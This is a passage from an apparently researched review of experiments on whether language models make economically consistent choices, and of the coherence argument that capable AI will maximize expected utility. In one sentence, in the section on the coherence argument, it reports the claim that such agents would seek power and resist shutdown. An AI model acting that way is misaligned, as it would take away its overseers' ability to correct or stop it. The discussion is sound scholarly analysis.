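Wang and colleagues also told their four models to act as people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities, education levels and occupations. None of the 14 personas significantly changed any model's CCEI in either domain. In separate games about sharing money and taking risks, the personas changed the models' decisions in about 36% of comparisons. A persona can evidently change a model's choices without making them less consistent.

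Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a very different result for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model's mean CCEI was 0.298 when it played an economist and 0.127 when it played a biotechnology expert, compared with 0.916 and 0.850 in two versions of a basic role. Andrews cites the study as evidence that expert roles substantially reduce consistency.

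These figures call for caution because Wen's table gives the GPT of Chen and colleagues a mean CCEI of 0.873, but their baseline means were 0.997 to 0.999. Wen also wrongly describes the price response as a measure of agreement with human decisions.

The biotechnology expert's score is also hard to believe. It is far below the 0.72 of random choosers, and it seems to conflict with the 88 GARP violations the table lists for this role. If that means 88 of 100 runs, the 12 consistent runs would add 0.12 to the mean, and the other 88 would have to average less than 0.01. But with the price range of the 2023 experiment, a chooser who spends the whole budget can't score below 0.1. Wen may have used other prices or another way of counting, but until someone reproduces the result, the rerun by Wang and colleagues is better evidence on personas.

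### Models from late 2026

There seem to be no published GARP tests of models released in late 2026. Andrews's review, revised in August 2026, lists only three GARP tests of language models, by Chen and colleagues, Wen, and Seror, and omits the 2025 rerun. The newest model in these four studies is the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Scores varied so much between models and wordings that neither GPT-3.5's failures nor GPT-4o's near-perfect scores reliably predict how current models would do.

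## What the results mean for the argument that capable AI will maximize utility

Many researchers who worry about AI risk have argued that capable AI systems will act as expected-utility maximizers. Such an agent assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this argument in the 2023 paper, but their finding that GPT's choices almost always fit some utility function can easily seem to support it.

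### The coherence argument

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) traces the argument to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In another paper, Omohundro wrote that a system's preferences always fit an expected utility function unless the system has "vulnerabilities" that make it "lose resources without benefit". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, made a similar case in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Both arguments concern dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

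Thornley, who rejects the argument, sets it out in three steps:

1. Agents that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

Proponents usually add that such agents would tend to seek power and resources and to resist shutdown. Grace (2021) defends a weaker version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, in which incoherence puts pressure on an agent to change, although the agent may never face a situation where incoherence leaves it worse off.

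The first step is a claim about logic, so no experiment on GPT-3.5 could confirm it. Budget choices are more relevant to the second step, since they can show whether more capable models make fewer contradictory choices. In the 2025 rerun by Wang and colleagues, the two large models scored higher than the two small ones.

According to the argument, agents become consistent because inconsistency makes them lose resources, but the models lost nothing by being inconsistent in these experiments. Nobody traded against GPT-3.5, and no allocation changed what it could afford in the next round. It made only small, separate allocations, with no plan to carry out and no resources to protect.

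### From GARP to expected utility

Even a perfect GARP score on the risk task wouldn't establish that capable AI will maximize expected utility. GARP requires only that some utility function over pairs of payoffs fits the choices. Maximizing expected utility also requires the chooser to value each payoff separately and weight it by its probability.

Suppose a chooser gets 0.5 dollars per point from asset A and 1 dollar per point from asset B, and buys 40 dollars of A and 20 of B. In the next round both assets return 1 dollar per point, and the chooser buys 30 dollars of A and 70 of B. These choices satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost 130 points in the first round, when the chooser spent 100. But the chooser bought less of A and more of B even though A had become relatively cheaper. If extra dollars never become more valuable as a payoff grows, this shift means that an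 extra dollar from A is worth at least as much as before, relative to one from B. An expected-utility maximizer would therefore not make both choices, whatever probabilities they gave the two assets.

A chooser can also satisfy GARP while following a dominated strategy, such as always putting 70 points on A and 30 on B. At returns of 0.5 and 0.8, this split yields 35 dollars if A pays out and 24 if B does. Because the two assets are equally likely to pay out, the chooser could have had an equivalent gamble, with 24 dollars from A or 35 from B, for 91.75 points, which is 8.25 fewer. GARP can't detect this loss because it ignores the stated probabilities.

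Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a stricter test in 2015. Choices pass it if and only if one set of beliefs and one concave utility function for money explain them all. The first of these choosers would fail, but the second would pass, because that chooser could believe that A is more likely to pay out. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

GPT-3.5 might well have passed a stricter test of expected utility, which requires a weight of 0.5 on the better of two equally likely payoffs. Its fitted weight was very close to that, and closer than people's. But a chooser who splits points in proportion to the returns would also pass, because that rule maximizes the expected square root of the payoff. So the stricter test couldn't rule out that GPT-3.5 was following a simple arithmetic rule either.

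### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's main objection is to the first step. Proponents most often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent's preferences can be represented by an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Thornley also reviews theorems that do concern sure losses or dominated strategies, but these either restrict only the agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete.

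Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may do neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Thornley argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being exploited if it never chooses anything it ranks strictly below an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, an agent offered the egg and a dollar might turn them down for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. It would end up a dollar worse off, although neither step went against its preferences. An agent following the policy would refuse the second trade and keep the album. Thornley argues that the policy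 blocks every money pump that relies on gaps and never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades.

Some commenters on the post objected mainly to its title, because the theorems are real and few people had claimed that they prove anything about every advanced AI. Thornley replied that he was targeting a weak claim, that every agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Another commenter argued that an advanced agent would find it worthwhile to work out which of two important options it valued more, and so would close the gaps in its preferences. This seems plausible for high-stakes choices, but it is a prediction about how such agents will reason rather than a theorem.

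A third objection is that an agent following Thornley's policy would eventually appear to have complete preferences, because each choice limits later ones. Thornley accepts that this would happen after a sufficiently wide variety of choices, but says it might take a very long time or never happen.

A high CCEI is compatible with incomplete preferences. The 2023 prompts required an answer in every round, so a model with a preferential gap would still have had to pick something, and the test would have counted its pick as a preference. The model could also have kept its later answers consistent with arbitrary earlier ones. A low CCEI doesn't show that preferences are incomplete either, since carelessness would also lower the score.

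Later studies report on "completeness" but use the word differently. Buchanan and Foster measure how often a model's answer is one of the options on offer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, look for confident answers that stay the same when the question changes form. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, check whether a model makes the same choice when the options swap places. To find a gap in Thornley's sense, an experimenter would have to take two options between which a model has no preference, improve one slightly, and see whether the model still has no preference.

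### Fitting a utility function and pursuing a goal

Another objection to the coherence argument is that its conclusion may rule out no behaviour, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can reward the agent for doing exactly what it did. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may care about sequences of trades and be getting what it wants.

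John Wentworth and David Lorell's post *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows when a utility function does restrict behaviour. In it, an agent moves between states over several steps, each action has only one possible result, and the agent values only the state it ends in. Suppose the agent can reach every state at every step but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal only if no other state is better than the one it started in. This must hold for every starting state, so the agent's behaviour fits only the trivial goal of valuing all states equally.

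The theorem extends this reasoning to all policies in the setting. A policy fits only the trivial goal if and only if its inconsistent choices link all the final states. If the agent could also receive rewards along the way, every policy would be optimal for some set of rewards. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a demanding requirement when an agent acts now to influence something much later. They call the theorem a toy mainly because it includes no uncertainty.

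The budget task falls between these cases. The utility function can depend only on the two amounts and must stay the same in every round, which is why nearly all random choosers fail. But each choice takes effect immediately, so the task never requires the model to act now for the sake of a later result.

The difference matters even over two rounds. Suppose a chooser has 100 points to spend in each round, and a point buys 0.8 kg of meat or 0.2 kg of tomatoes in the first round and the reverse in the second. If they split their points in proportion to the returns, they get 64 kg of meat and 4 kg of tomatoes, then 4 kg of meat and 64 kg of tomatoes, or 68 kg of each in total. Spending every point on the food with the higher return in each round would have yielded 80 kg of each. The proportional splitter has a perfect CCEI, but if they care about their final stock, their strategy is dominated.

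GPT-3.5's fitted food preferences imply nearly this split. The split wasn't a mistake in this experiment, because the goods didn't accumulate from round to round. An experiment where goods accumulated and the model knew how many rounds remained would better test whether it can pursue a goal over time.

### Evidence from broader tests

Mazeika and colleagues regard budget experiments like the 2023 one as too narrow to reveal a model's values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, allowing for some random variation.

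As models became more capable, a fitted utility function predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

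The results from Mazeika and colleagues are much broader evidence for the coherence argument than the CCEI of GPT-3.5, because the outcomes vary widely and the trend across models matches the prediction. Their main weakness is that they rely mostly on stated preferences. The model only says which outcome it prefers, such as saving a painting, so the results show that different ways of asking give similar answers, but not that the model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

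In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the consistency of the answers themselves. For 100 of the outcomes, they wrote three better and three worse versions of each, then had models choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. Models met this standard in 59.5% of comparisons on average, and their scores ranged from 10.1% for a base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. In an example on the paper's website, where the alternative was saving an alligator, another version of GLM-4.5 was less likely to choose ten minutes of human happiness than ten minutes of mild happiness.

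The standard is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. The best-fitting steadily rising or falling curve accounted for 93% of the variation in each model's choices on average, and the models ranked versions of the same outcome correctly 97.3% of the time. So their preferences mostly moved in the right direction, but a trader could still find cycles in them.

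Scores in the study also had no simple relationship with model size. GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning scored 74.3%, compared with 58.6% for the full GPT-5.4. Turning reasoning on improved the score for five of the six models tested with and without it, by as much as 33 percentage points, but lowered it for GLM-4.5.

Tak and colleagues tested the four axioms of expected utility directly, and they also found more violations in models that answered without reasoning first. However, their examples of two of the tests instruct the model to maximize its monetary gain. High scores on those tests may show only that the model can follow this instruction, not that it would maximize unprompted. In separate gambling tasks without the instruction, the small model Qwen3-4B with reasoning came close to maximizing expected money, but it never gambled after a prompt to act mildly fearful.

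Tak and colleagues also print a transcript that shows how little a forced answer can reveal about a model's preferences. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the same model reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) turned language models' inconsistent probabilities and preference cycles into specific sets of bets and trades that would extract money from them. They also reduced these inconsistencies by processing the models' outputs afterwards. That makes the system harder to exploit, but its designers make the correction, whereas according to the coherence argument, capable agents should correct themselves.

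Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come closer to testing decisions. They gave four models medical cases and asked them to make a diagnosis or defer the decision. Separately, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

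| Model | Decisions that fit the estimated costs | Decisions that fit the costs the model stated | Fit with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some set of costs, but not with the costs the models gave when asked. The broader reading of Mazeika and colleagues requires inferring how a model will act from its stated preferences, and this mismatch makes that inference risky. The consistency is also weak evidence in the conditions where the models almost always deferred, because a model that always defers is perfectly consistent with giving deferral a cost of zero.

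When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability to the prompt, the models became more consistent, but their estimated penalty for deferring also rose. A clearer probability might help an agent with a fixed goal decide better, but it should not change the penalty the agent places on deferring.

These studies give some support to the claim that models tend to become more consistent as they become more capable or reason for longer, but much less to the stronger claim that one stable utility function guides what a model does across situations.

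### Training for consistency

If capable models do become more consistent, it may be because developers train them to be. Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI as a training penalty. A developer would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices, and penalize the model more the less consistent those choices are. This requires no human labels, and a second model could search for problems that expose contradictions. The developer could also put different wordings of the same problem in one batch, so that the penalty would cover inconsistencies caused by changes of wording like the one that caused GPT-3.5 to fail.

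Andrews didn't train a model this way, but *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports training experiments with a related method that penalizes a model when a trader can profit from its inconsistent answers.

A model could also avoid a GARP penalty by following one of the simple rules that always pass. Andrews stresses the more general point that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and goals. In the social task, for example, a model would have a penalty of zero whether it always kept every point for itself or always divided the points equally with the stranger.
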